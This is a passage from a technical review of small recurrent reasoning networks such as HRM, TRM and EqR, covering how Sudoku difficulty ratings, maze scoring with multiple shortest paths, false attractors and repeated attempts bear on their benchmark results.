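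These results support the assumption behind filtering, but CRAM's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Antipov does not say how CRAM's designers sorted the puzzles into groups. CRAM also works much like a search program, since it relies on several attempts from random grids, so its effort should follow a search program's more closely than TRM's would.

EqR's learned stopping rule provides another measure of effort. Huang and colleagues raised the segment limit in stages and recorded the average number of segments used on 2,048 random test puzzles. The last column is calculated from these averages. For example, raising the limit from 16 to 64 allowed 48 more segments but added only 5.5 to the average, so on average about 11% of the puzzles were still running in each added segment.

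| Limit on segments | Average used | Puzzles solved | Share still running, on average, since the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 | 84.0% | – |
| 64 | 10.9 | 90.1% | 11% |
| 256 | 23.8 | 93.7% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 58.7 | 95.3% | 5% |

About 64% of the puzzles have backtrack ratings of 10 or more, but at most about 11% of all the puzzles were still running by segment 64, so EqR must have stopped within 64 segments on at least four in five of the highly rated ones. A high backtrack rating is a poor way to identify the few puzzles that took up most of the computation.

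Tests of the ratings probably gave different results because they used different ranges of puzzles. tchauffi's bands and the 2024 study include puzzles that need little or no guessing, while Krishna and colleagues used only puzzles that enthusiasts had picked out as hard. A rating can separate a Kaggle puzzle from a forum puzzle and still rank the forum puzzles in the wrong order.

### What a filter keeps

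Keeping only the highest-rated puzzles has a predictable side effect. Let $X$ be a puzzle's difficulty for a search program and $Y$ its difficulty for a network. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured this correlation over all Sudokus, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

Keeping the top 1% by $X$ means keeping puzzles above a cutoff of $c = 2.33$. The average difficulty of the kept puzzles for the search program is

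$$E[X \mid X > c] = \frac{\varphi(c)}{0.01} = \frac{0.0267}{0.01} = 2.67$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. Their average difficulty for the network is the correlation times this figure:

$$E[Y \mid X > c] = 0.5 \times 2.67 = 1.33$$

The kept puzzles are hard for the network too, but their difficulty for it is only half as extreme as their ratings. About 13% of them are among the hardest 1% for the network, and about 6% are easier for it than an average puzzle. A stricter filter raises the search program's average score more than the network's. Keeping only the top 0.1% raises the search program's average to 3.37 and the network's to 1.68.

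The other half of the kept puzzles' extreme difficulty comes from weaknesses specific to the search program used to select them. For instance, a researcher who filtered with t-dillon's simple program would have kept 17-clue puzzles that faster programs solve almost without guessing.

Combining several solvers reduces the problem. If four programs rated every puzzle, and each program's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the others' and with difficulty for the network, filtering by the average rating would raise the kept puzzles' difficulty for it from 1.33 to 1.69. Even a very large number of programs would raise it only to 1.88, because their ratings would not reflect weaknesses specific to the network.

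Filtering also makes a rating less useful for comparing the puzzles that remain. In this example, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty falls from 0.5 among all puzzles to about 0.18 among the kept ones, because the kept puzzles have similar ratings.

This could explain why Krishna and colleagues found only weak correlations, but not why they were negative. The correlations may be negative because enthusiasts value more than one kind of difficulty. Suppose a puzzle gets onto the forum list if it needs either many guesses or very advanced human techniques. A listed puzzle with a low backtrack rating would then usually be there because it needs advanced techniques. If needing those techniques also makes a puzzle harder for a network, the low-rated puzzles on the list would be the harder ones for it. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could by comparing the network's failures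 with ratings based on human techniques.

Studies of human solvers show the same mismatch. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, by Pelánek, draws on Křivánek's tests of three ratings. One counted the steps a backtracking program took, and the other two were based on methods that improve a full grid through random changes. All three predicted how hard people found the puzzles much less well than a rating that imitates human solving. Pelánek did not find this surprising, since the programs solve puzzles very differently from people. Networks may differ from search programs as much as people do.

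### Failures on nearly solved puzzles

Researchers who test only on hard puzzles usually assume that a network that solves them can also solve easy ones. Ren and Liu tested this assumption for HRM in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, using complete Sudoku grids with one row, or only one cell, blanked out. A person can fill a single blank by finding the digit missing from its row.

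HRM kept a correct answer on such puzzles only about 75% of the time. In a typical failure, it had the right answer after one or two segments and then changed it to a wrong one. In rarer cases, it never found the answer to a puzzle with a single blank. HRM writes a digit into every cell, including those that hold clues, and nothing in its design forces it to copy the clues correctly, so it can turn a nearly finished grid into a wrong one.

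The fault also undermines the reasoning behind HRM's training. HRM adjusts its parameters by looking back through only one segment, which saves a great deal of computation. Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut by assuming that a solved puzzle leaves the network at a fixed point:

$$z^* = F(z^*, x)$$

Here $F$ is one segment, $x$ is the puzzle, and $z^*$ is the internal state that holds the solution. At a fixed point, the effect of the parameters $\theta$ on the state is

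$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. If $J$ is small, looking back through one segment gives nearly the right answer. The argument does not apply if the state keeps changing after the network has found the solution.

On the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, however, Ren and Liu found that HRM kept every solution it reached. Krishna and colleagues saw almost the same in TRM on forum puzzles. The flexible version solved 875 of them, and although it lost 16 of those solutions, it had recovered them all by segment 512. The fixed version solved 919 and lost none. Researchers who tested these networks only on hard puzzles would have concluded that they were stable.

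Ren and Liu blame the training. Each segment is trained to turn a puzzle directly into its full solution, and the training set contains no nearly finished grids. A segment may turn a hard puzzle into a partial solution that later segments have to finish, but this happens only late in training and nobody controls it. Ren and Liu compare HRM to image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. These generators need training at every level of noise, but HRM was trained only on the equivalent of the noisiest examples.

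HRM's training examples from Sudoku-Extreme have been described as extremely hard, but about a quarter of Sudoku-Extreme comes from easy collections. The training set lacks nearly full grids, and even its Kaggle puzzles leave about 46 cells blank. Kaggle puzzles, which HRM trained on, and puzzles with one blank cell, which it sometimes fails, both have a backtrack rating of 0, so the rating does not distinguish between them.

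To fix the fault, Ren and Liu made several easier copies of each training puzzle by filling in a random share of its blank cells with the correct digits. After this training, HRM no longer failed on nearly solved puzzles or drifted away from correct answers. When two puzzles had the same cells blank, its internal states also went through nearly identical sequences, which suggests it relied less on the particular digits.

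Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 54.5% to 59.9%. This gain is less certain than the repair itself, because the scores reported for HRM without the extra puzzles differ by more than the gain. Wang and colleagues reported 55.0% and Huang and colleagues reported 61.0%, though these runs may have differed in other ways.

### The length of the inference chain

Researchers can measure a puzzle's difficulty by how many rounds of deduction it requires instead of how often a program has to guess. *What must be built in?* does this for 4×4 Sudokus, which use the digits 1 to 4 and have 2×2 boxes. In each round, or "wave", every cell with only one possible digit left is filled at once. A puzzle's depth is the number of waves needed to complete it, which ranges from one to five.

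The puzzle below has five clues and a depth of three.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | *2 (wave 2)* | 3 | *4 (wave 1)* |
| **B** | *3 (wave 1)* | *4 (wave 2)* | *1 (wave 2)* | 2 |
| **C** | *2 (wave 2)* | 1 | *4 (wave 3)* | *3 (wave 2)* |
| **D** | 4 | *3 (wave 3)* | *2 (wave 3)* | *1 (wave 3)* |

At the start, A4 has a 1 and a 3 in its row and a 2 in its column, so it must be 4. That 4 leaves 3 as the only candidate at C4, which is filled in the next wave. Row C then lacks only a 4, which goes in C3 in the third wave. No solver that works by these deductions can fill C3 sooner, however many cells it handles at once.

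There are 13,579,392 incomplete 4×4 puzzles with a single solution, and the study checked that this one rule solves all of them. A program like Norvig's would therefore never guess, and every puzzle would have a backtrack rating of 0. Yet some were far harder than others for the networks in the study. The table shows the share of puzzles solved at each depth. Each depth has 300 test puzzles, and none of their solution grids appear in the training set.

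| Depth in waves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of empty cells | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| Network that learns one wave, applied repeatedly by a program | 100% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| Recurrent network | 99.1% | 84.1% | 51.7% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Single-pass network | 99.8% | 86.9% | 43.7% | 14.4% | 9.6% |
| Random legal moves | 100% | 49.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 7.0% |

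These are spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. Ordinary networks of the same size ranked in the same order overall.

Deeper puzzles also have more empty cells, and each extra cell is another chance to make a mistake. The study therefore estimated the effect of depth among puzzles with the same number of empty cells and the same type of solution grid. Each additional wave cut the odds of success by about 46% for the recurrent network and 60% for the single-pass network, so chain length measures a source of difficulty that a count of clues or blanks does not.

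Accuracy also varied among puzzles of the same depth. If grids that differ only by swaps of digits, rows and columns are grouped together, the 288 filled grids form two families, of 96 and 192. On puzzles of depth three, the recurrent network solved 91.3% of those from the smaller family and 41.4% of those from the larger one. The smaller family is more symmetrical, so a few clues may be enough for a network to complete the grid from a remembered pattern, though the study did not test this.

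The first network in the table also shows that every measure of difficulty depends on the solver. When a network learns to carry out one wave and a program repeats it, a depth-5 puzzle is hardly harder for the network than a depth-1 puzzle.

Chain length is harder to define on a 9×9 grid, where the simple rules often reach a point where they can't fill any more cells. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* counts each digit given to a stuck solver as one round of chain depth. Without that help, a solver might have to try several digits and follow each to a contradiction. Chain length therefore doesn't measure the search a puzzle requires. Counting backtracks does, but it misses long deductions made without guessing. A hard forum puzzle can require both, so neither number alone can describe its difficulty.

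The smaller and more accurate of that paper's two networks solved 80% of the boards in the first of its 32 stages and needed up to about 16 stages only for hard boards. Its solving time was only loosely tied to chain depth.

Because depth in the 4×4 study is exact, the researchers could also train networks on easy puzzles and test them on hard ones. The recurrent network solved 43.1% of depth-4 puzzles and 39.0% of depth-5 puzzles when trained only on depths 1 and 2. When trained on all depths, it solved 27.8% and 21.4%. The researchers suggest that puzzles with few clues encourage a network to recall whole solutions, while shallow puzzles teach local rules. Recall is much easier on a 4×4 grid, so the effect may not carry over to Sudoku-Extreme.

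### Testing with hard puzzles only

Filtering for hard puzzles removes easy points and leaves room to compare strong networks. Krishna and colleagues' two versions of TRM scored 59.2% and 74.4% on the forum puzzles within the usual 16 segments. Jolicoeur-Martineau's corresponding versions scored 74.7% and 87.4% on the full test set, which includes the easy collections. So the forum puzzles as a group are harder for networks, though their ratings do little to predict which individual puzzles are harder.

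However, a low score on a set of only hard puzzles is difficult to interpret. On depth-5 puzzles alone, the single-pass network in the 4×4 study would score 9.6%, hardly better than random legal moves. A researcher with only that figure could not tell that the network solves nearly every depth-1 puzzle, or that its accuracy drops with each added wave. To find where a network starts to fail, researchers need puzzles on both sides of that point.

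A network with a high score can still fail on easy puzzles, as HRM does on some nearly solved grids. A small test is enough to check for this. If a network solves 75% of such puzzles, the chance that it solves twenty in a row is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Twenty nearly solved grids would therefore almost certainly have revealed a problem that did not appear in a test of 422,786 puzzles.

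## Scoring mazes that have several shortest paths

A proper Sudoku has one solution, but a maze can have many shortest paths. *Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 1,000 test mazes in Maze-Hard have several. The dataset stores only one path for each maze, so exact-match scoring can count a correct path as wrong. A network can also raise its score by learning which of the equally short paths the data-generating program tends to produce.

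### Six correct answers and one stored path

In an open 3×3 grid, every shortest path from the top left corner to the bottom right makes two moves right and two moves down, in any order. A program can count these paths by writing a 1 on the start, then giving every other cell the sum of the numbers on its neighbours that are one move closer to the start.

```
1  1  1
1  2  3
1  3  6
```

Six shortest paths lead to the goal. If the dataset stores only one of them and a solver picks one of the six at random, the solver would match the stored answer one time in six and score about 17%, even though all its answers are correct.

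Large mazes with scattered walls have many small versions of this grid. Where a path turns, it uses three cells of a 2×2 square. If the fourth cell is open, the path can go around the other side of the square without getting longer. If a shortest path has ten such turns that don't overlap, the maze has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 shortest paths. A path of more than 110 moves usually has many turns, so a maze with only one shortest path would be unusual.

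### Learning the solver's preferences

The stored paths come from A*, which chooses the next cell to explore by adding the moves made to reach it and the distance left. In the open 3×3 grid this total is 4 for all nine cells, so it doesn't favour any path. The program keeps the first route it finds to a cell and ignores later ones of the same length, so the stored path depends on the order in which it looks at neighbours.

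Lehnert and colleagues dealt with this by making two kinds of data. In one, A* always breaks ties the same way, so each maze has one expected answer. They note that a Transformer trained on these data learns the tie-breaking rules along with the task. On more than 90% of test mazes, their networks that write out the steps of A* before the path reproduced sequences of thousands of symbols without an error. They could not have done this without learning how A* breaks ties.

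An exact-match score therefore mixes two abilities. If a network draws some shortest path on a share $s$ of the mazes, and a share $m$ of those paths are the stored ones, then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} = s \times m$$

Suppose two networks each find a shortest path in 90% of mazes. If one has learned which shortest path the program tends to choose and matches it in 95% of those mazes, it scores 85.5%. If the other matches it in half of them, it scores 45%, although it is just as good at finding shortest paths.

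### Lehnert and colleagues' scoring rules

For data with fixed tie-breaking, Lehnert and colleagues required an exact match with the output of A*, including the search steps if the network wrote them. For data with random tie-breaking, they sampled 64 answers from the network for each maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained a shortest path.

The second rule does not penalize a network for choosing a different shortest path, but it is very generous because it allows 64 attempts at each maze. If each attempt independently finds a shortest path with probability $p$, the network solves the maze with probability $1-(1-p)^{64}$, so a network that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would score 96%.

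Lehnert and colleagues also used a score that, unlike exact match, gives partial credit for routes that are valid but too long. It divides the length of the shortest path by the length of the best route the network found, so a 120-move route in a maze with a 111-move shortest path earns 0.925.

### Which rule the published scores follow

The evidence suggests that the published Maze-Hard scores of HRM and TRM count a path as correct only if it exactly matches a single reference path. Yu and colleagues state that the scores use this rule, and *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* lists both as exact accuracy. HRM's training also rewards the network for stopping only when its answer equals the stored one. However, Wang and colleagues write that a path is correct if it is valid and as short as possible, which would allow any shortest path.

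Yu and colleagues accept any shortest path. Their program checks that the output keeps all the walls and both endpoints, and that the marked cells form a single path as short as the one breadth-first search finds. They tested DRLM, a network that starts from a grid of random symbols and revises every cell at once. The same network then rates the revised grid and keeps it only if the rating improves. They also tested three diffusion models, which likewise generate an answer by gradually removing noise. The table groups Maze-Hard scores by scoring rule. QRR is the recurrent network from *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*.

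| Accepted answer | Network | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stored path only | HRM | 74.5% |
| Stored path only | TRM | 85.3% |
| Stored path only | QRR | 85.8% |
| Stored path only | FPRM | 86.4% |
| Any shortest path | DRLM | 73.0% |
| Any shortest path | LDDM | 39.3% |
| Any shortest path | MGDM | 10.4% |
| Any shortest path | UDLM | 0.0% |

Every stored path is a shortest path, so a network would score at least as high under Yu and colleagues' rule as under exact match. TRM would score at least 85.3% under their rule, at least 12 points more than DRLM's 73.0%. HRM would score at least 74.5%, but with 1,000 mazes, that lead over DRLM could be due to chance. DRLM's exact-match score could be far below 73.0%, because Yu and colleagues trained it on rotated and mirrored copies of each maze. If the stored paths tend to go right before going down, the mirrored copies train the network to do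 the opposite.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of HRM with an earlier Transformer is less clear. They say the Transformer scored under 20% on 30×30 mazes with 64 attempts per maze, whereas HRM had one attempt. But Nolte and colleagues list what seems to be the same result, 19.3%, as an exact match.

The high exact-match scores also suggest that the networks have learned which shortest paths the solver tends to choose. If each stored path were chosen uniformly at random from the maze's shortest paths, no network could match more than half the answers on mazes that all have at least two. HRM, TRM, QRR and FPRM score between 74.5% and 86.4%, so the stored paths must follow a pattern that these networks have at least partly learned. The limit of one half is not strict, because random tie-breaking inside A* doesn't make all paths equally likely. But chance alone could hardly produce such scores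 when each path has dozens of turns.

The scores of TRM, QRR and FPRM are also within 1.1 points of each other, less than the margin of error of about 2 points. They may have reached a ceiling because the networks can't predict which of several equally short paths is marked correct. If so, Maze-Hard can no longer show which network is best at finding paths.

### Extra steps and conflicting targets

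Extra steps did not help Huang and colleagues' networks on Maze-Hard, which they attribute to the dataset storing only one answer per maze. Training rewards one of a maze's shortest paths and penalizes the rest. They explain the effect using attractors, which are internal states that draw nearby states toward them. Each shortest path should have its own attractor, but training strengthens only the one for the stored path. The network ends up with several weak attractors, and further steps may carry it from the stored path to another correct one. They say random starting states and added noise can then do harm, because they help a network reach more of the correct answers that training penalizes.

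The open 3×3 grid shows how conflicting targets can harm a network that fills in all cells at once. Suppose the training data contain the six paths equally often. The best possible estimate of the chance that each cell lies on the stored path is then:

```
S    1/2  1/6
1/2  2/3  1/2
1/6  1/2  G
```

A network that marks every cell whose chance of being on the path is above one half would mark the centre and leave two corners blank. The other four cells each have a chance of exactly one half. If the network marks all four, it draws a cross, and if it marks none, the centre is isolated. Tossing a coin for each of the four would produce a valid path only a quarter of the time. A network that writes its path one move at a time avoids the problem, because each move can depend on the ones already chosen.

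The labels in Maze-Hard appear to be more consistent than this, because otherwise exact-match scores above 85% would not be possible. Huang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that training on one of several solutions makes learning ill-posed. They compared Maze-Hard with Maze-Unique, where extra steps did help, but the two sets also contain different kinds of maze, and Huang and colleagues used networks of different sizes. They acknowledge that the scores are not comparable for this reason.

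Yu and colleagues' results show that extra computation can help on Maze-Hard. DRLM solved 62.9% of the mazes after applying its network 8 times, 69.3% after 16 and 73.0% after 128, although its training data also stored one path per maze. Most corrections that turned a wrong draft into a right one removed surplus path cells. DRLM differs from the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues studied, and it keeps its best draft, but its gains suggest that the scoring could explain some of the lack of improvement in their tests. Rescoring their runs with any shortest path accepted would show how much.

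### Maze-Unique

Huang and colleagues built Maze-Unique from mazes without loops, so only one path connects the start to the goal. For each maze, they drew pairs of start and goal cells, kept those whose path length fell within a target range, and removed mazes that appeared in both the training and test sets. Each set has 1,000 mazes. The mean path length is 119.8 moves, about six more than in Maze-Hard.

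Since direct-prediction networks scored zero here too, ambiguous labels can't be the main reason they fail on Maze-Hard.

Other researchers have adopted Maze-Unique. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* includes it because a single correct answer makes it easier to study whether a network settles. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) use it as the path-finding test in *Flow Reasoning Models*. Exact match is a fair way to score Maze-Unique, but the same networks still get widely different scores in different papers.

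| Network | Huang and colleagues | *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* | Helbling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0.3% | 51.9% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 44.9% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| EqR | 93.0% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| FPRM | – | 94.7% | 100.0% |

Much of the difference probably comes from network size. Huang and colleagues found that larger networks could solve nearly all of Maze-Unique, which would have hidden the effects they wanted to study, so they cut the networks to one layer and represented each cell with 128 numbers instead of 512. Their HRM for mazes has 5.26 million parameters. Helbling and colleagues appear to repeat this HRM's score of 0.3%, but list it with 27.3 million parameters, the size of the Sudoku version. EqR's two scores come from different amounts of computation. It scored 88.9% with one attempt of 64 segments and 93.0% with 128 attempts.

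A score on Maze-Unique is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network's size and the number of attempts. Larger networks also have little room left to improve on this set. Helbling and colleagues report 99.9% for their network and 100.0% for both FPRM and a diffusion model with 8 million parameters.

### Dead-end filling

Removing the loops also changes the task, because a solver can then use dead-end filling. In each round, it closes every dead end except the start and the goal. In the maze below, the numbers show the round in which each cell closes, and the stars mark the cells that remain.

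```
S  *  *  #  1
#  #  *  #  2
3  4  *  *  *
2  #  #  #  *
1  #  1  2  G
```

In a maze without loops, repeatedly closing dead ends always leaves only the path from start to goal. Each cell between the start and goal on this path has an open neighbour on both sides along the path, so it never becomes a dead end. Every open cell off the path belongs to a side branch, which always has an end that can be closed because it has no loops.

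The solver closes a cell or leaves it open based only on the cell's four neighbours. It doesn't need the cell's distance from the start, and it never compares the lengths of two routes because there is only one route. The example takes four rounds, although its path has eight moves.

Dead-end filling fails when a maze has loops. In the open 3×3 grid, every cell has at least two open neighbours, so the method closes nothing. In most Maze-Hard mazes, it would remove the side branches but leave a network of loops, and the solver would still have to find the shorter way around each one. Maze-Unique leaves out this part of the problem, so a high score there shows that a network can find the route between two cells, but not that it can find the shortest of several.

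Maze-Unique is easier than Maze-Hard for some networks and harder for others. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, QRR scored 97.0% on Maze-Unique and 85.8% on Maze-Hard, and a retrained FPRM scored 94.7% and 85.3%. HRM scored only 51.9% on Maze-Unique and 74.5% on Maze-Hard, and TRM scored 58.0% and 85.3%. If all four networks had learned dead-end filling, HRM and TRM would probably not have done so much worse on Maze-Unique, where that method works.

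A test could score by exact match and still require comparing routes, because a maze with loops can have a single shortest path. If two routes around a loop take 10 and 12 moves, only the 10-move route is correct. Ordinary random walls almost never produce such a maze at this length. All 1,000 test mazes in Maze-Hard have several shortest paths, so the share with only one is probably below 0.3%. It would be quicker to start from a maze without loops and remove a few walls, as Gupta and Li do, then keep the maze only if it has one shortest path to the goal.

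## Do the networks reason step by step or guess repeatedly?

A score doesn't show how a network reached its answers. Researchers can read a complete grid from HRM at any point in its run, but they disagree about what these intermediate grids show. Wang and colleagues saw signs of a search with backtracking. Ren and Liu argue that HRM moves from one guess to another until one happens to be right.

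### HRM's intermediate grids

Wang and colleagues obtained a grid at a given step by applying HRM's high-level module once more to its two current internal states and reading off a symbol for each cell. In mazes, HRM seemed to try several routes at once, drop those that were blocked or too long, and then draw a rough solution and correct it. In Sudoku, the way the grid changed resembled depth-first search, the guess-and-backtrack method that Norvig's program uses. Wang and colleagues say that definitively identifying HRM's algorithm is beyond the scope of their paper.

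HRM's behavior only loosely resembles depth-first search. A search program works on a partly blank grid and empties cells when it backtracks, whereas HRM puts a digit in every cell at every step. A changed digit could therefore be an undone guess or just part of a switch from one faulty grid to another. Wang and colleagues did not compare HRM's changes with those a search program would make.

In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) interpret the same pictures differently. They point out that rule violations gradually disappear from the Sudoku grids, and conclude that HRM "isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining".

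### Flat error, then a sudden drop

Ren and Liu measured HRM's error after each segment. Averaged over the test puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as one would expect from gradual refinement. But on a single puzzle, it usually drops quickly to a fairly low value, stays there for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches it.

Both observations can be true. Suppose HRM has a 10% chance of solving each unsolved puzzle in each segment and makes no partial progress before solving it. Of 1,000 puzzles, 900 are unsolved after one segment, 810 after two and about 349 after ten. The average error falls smoothly even though no puzzle is ever partly solved. A smooth fall in the average over many puzzles therefore can't show that HRM refines its answers. The same applies to Rodrigues and Kang's finding that the number of wrong cells falls steadily over HRM's 16 segments.

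Ren and Liu also plotted how the internal state moves along the two directions in which it varies most, and sorted the paths into four types.

| Type | What the internal state does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps away in a new direction | Correct |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
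| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

HRM applies 24 layers in each segment, so a drop from high error to zero within one segment could result from a long series of deductions. Ren and Liu's curves show that progress is very uneven, but they don't show that the last segment was a single lucky guess.

### False fixed points

In a non-trivial failure, HRM settles on a wrong grid that further segments don't change. Ren and Liu examined one puzzle that HRM solved only after a long delay and found two attractors, one for the solution and one for a wrong grid. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when they started it closer to the correct attractor, but when they started it closer to the false one, it stayed there for many segments or forever.

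Ren and Liu use a count of broken rules, much like the simplest energy function for a Sudoku grid, to explain why HRM can get stuck at a false attractor. Each surplus copy of a digit in a row, column or box adds 1 to the count. The count rises slightly on the way from the false attractor to the correct one before falling to 0, so a process that accepted only improvements would stay at the false attractor. Ren and Liu say it would be premature to claim that HRM minimizes this count.

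Networks other than HRM also have false fixed points. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs that, in 51 selected cases, changing the input to a very small network trained on 4×4 Sudokus removes a wrong attracting fixed point. The proofs do not cover whether the network then finds the right answer, which the paper measured by running the networks.

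Training seems to create many of these traps. Helbling and colleagues studied a network that takes its own earlier output as input. With the usual training, its internal state changed less and less as it ran longer, while its answers grew more confident and more wrong. They then trained it on the states it reaches when it runs by itself, and its average score on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 32.6% to 99.2% with no change to its design. Networks that repeat their layers therefore need not tend to settle on wrong grids.

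Krishna and colleagues found that one trained version of TRM failed on 469 of 1,000 forum puzzles. Every failure was a full grid that visibly broke the rules, so a program could have rejected it instantly. The researchers then gave a backtracking program the four digits that TRM rated most likely for each blank cell and had it search for a valid combination. The program solved 754 puzzles, compared with TRM's 531. Its score barely changed with only two or three digits per cell.

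The gain shows that TRM often had the right digits among its candidates but output a grid whose digits conflicted. It failed to check that the digits were consistent, which both careful reasoning and systematic search require. The gain doesn't show that the combined system is a good solver, because a backtracking program can solve these puzzles on its own.

### Many attempts at one puzzle

If HRM guesses, more guesses should help. Ren and Liu tested this in three ways. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle to make nine more versions of it. They ran ten copies of HRM saved at different points in the second half of one training run. They also trained HRM on extra, partly solved puzzles, which had also fixed its failures on nearly finished grids. When they had several runs on a puzzle, they discarded those in which HRM never chose to stop and took a majority vote among the rest.

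| Method | Without easier training puzzles | With easier training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved copies | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The starting score was 54.5% in an earlier version of the paper. The full method apparently uses about 100 runs per puzzle, so its 96.9% is not comparable with single-attempt scores such as TRM's 87.4%.

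The gain from relabelling is the best evidence in the table for Ren and Liu's view. A solver that relied only on deduction would either solve every relabelled version of a puzzle or solve none. HRM treats each digit as an unrelated symbol and can solve one version but not another, even though its training included relabelled puzzles.

However, the runs are far from independent guesses. If every run had a 55% chance of solving every puzzle, the chance of all ten runs failing would be 0.45¹⁰, or about 0.03%. Voting over the relabelled puzzles would then bring the score close to 100%, provided that wrong runs rarely agreed. The actual score was 73.2%, so HRM fails on many puzzles under most relabellings. Something about these puzzles makes them hard for HRM, as one would expect if it were carrying out a procedure that works on some puzzles and not on others.

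On Maze-Hard, voting across the saved copies raised HRM's score from 74.5% to 92.1%. Swapping start and goal, the maze equivalent of relabelling, raised it only to 76.7%, and the two together gave 93.3%. Part of the gain may arise because voting selects whichever shortest path the stored answers usually follow. Single attempts by several networks level off near 86%, below the scores with voting, so the stored paths must be more predictable than single attempts suggest. Ren and Liu rarely saw long delays in mazes, where most failures came from HRM drifting away from an answer rather than from false attractors.

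A network can make several attempts at a puzzle in one run. According to Glass and colleagues, Dillon trained one network to carry four internal states in parallel, and it solved 96.9% of Sudoku-Extreme with the compute of a single network. That nearly matches the 97% from running several networks and keeping the answer from the first to stop.

### Longer runs or fresh starts

Ren and Liu argue that a deliberate reasoner would gain little from extra attempts. Huang and colleagues offer a more detailed account, in which the benefit depends on a puzzle's attractors. They ran 512 random starts over 256 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and found four situations:

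- **No correct attractor.** The network settles only on wrong grids, so neither longer runs nor fresh starts help.
- **Correct and false attractors.** Fresh starts help most, because some of them lead to the correct attractor.
- **A correct attractor that is hard to reach.** Fresh starts help, and longer runs help a state that is only weakly drawn in.
- **A broad correct attractor.** One run is usually enough if it lasts long enough.

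EqR's training changes aim to produce more puzzles of the last kind. On Sudoku-Extreme, they raised accuracy on a single attempt by less than two points, so most of EqR's gain came at test time, from longer runs and from making 128 attempts per puzzle.

To choose among the attempts, Huang and colleagues keep the one whose state changes least over its last three segments. If each step near an attractor $z^*$ shrinks distances by at least a factor $L < 1$, then

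$$\lVert z - z^* \rVert \le \frac{\lVert f(z) - z \rVert}{1 - L}$$

where $f(z)$ is the next state. With $L = 0.9$, a state that moves by 0.01 in one step is within 0.1 of the attractor. The inequality doesn't say whether that attractor holds the right answer. With an ordinary TRM, picking the most settled run could do worse than a majority vote, because runs also settle on false attractors. After the training changes it did better.

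If anything, the gains from restarts rule out blind guessing. For 128 attempts to include a success 99% of the time, each attempt needs a 3.5% chance of success. Filling the blank cells of a hard Sudoku with random digits would have no realistic chance, so each attempt must already have excluded nearly every wrong grid. Any guessing that remains is among a few plausible grids.

Running longer from a single start also improves accuracy. On 2,048 test puzzles, a single run of 64 segments solved 90.9%, and 128 such runs raised this to 97.9%. One run of 1,024 segments reached 96.1%, about three-quarters of that gain with an eighth of the computation.

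*Resample the Answer* (2026) measured how many of a recurrent network's failures on Sudoku-Extreme come from getting trapped in false attractors. The network kept running on puzzles it had failed in a standard run, without noise or restarts. After another 16 runs' worth of steps, it had solved 73.8% of them. False attractors can therefore account for at most 26.2% of the failures, and the rest were runs that ended too soon. On another test set, PPBench, continuing solved only 15.6% of the failed puzzles, so false attractors may be much more common there.

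The paper also reports experiments that changed parts of the network's state between runs. Drawing a new current answer from the network's probabilities removed about 57% of the failures that remained after continuing. Changing only the scratch state never removed more than 1.8%. This suggests that a stuck network is stuck on a particular answer.

HRM seems more prone to traps than TRM. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, going from 16 segments to 320 corrected about 52% of TRM's failures but only 20% of HRM's. Ren and Liu's claim that false attractors are the main limit on accuracy is therefore plausible for HRM, the network they studied, but doesn't carry over to TRM.

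### Stopping early

Ge and Liao's view that HRM refines its answers builds on experiments they ran with Poggio in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025). They removed HRM's high-level module and doubled the size of the other one. The simpler network did as well as HRM on Sudoku or slightly better, and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM on the same type of processor. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, also found in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the two-module design added little on that test. Repeating segments and refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training.

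In testing, the released HRM always runs the maximum number of segments. Ge and colleagues instead let it stop once its learned stopping estimate passed a threshold. In an early version of their paper, they reported scores above 90% for a simplified HRM that could stop early. They dropped that claim in the October 2025 version and concluded that stopping early does not improve accuracy and that running the maximum number of segments works best. Other groups that reran HRM got scores of only about 57% and 61%.

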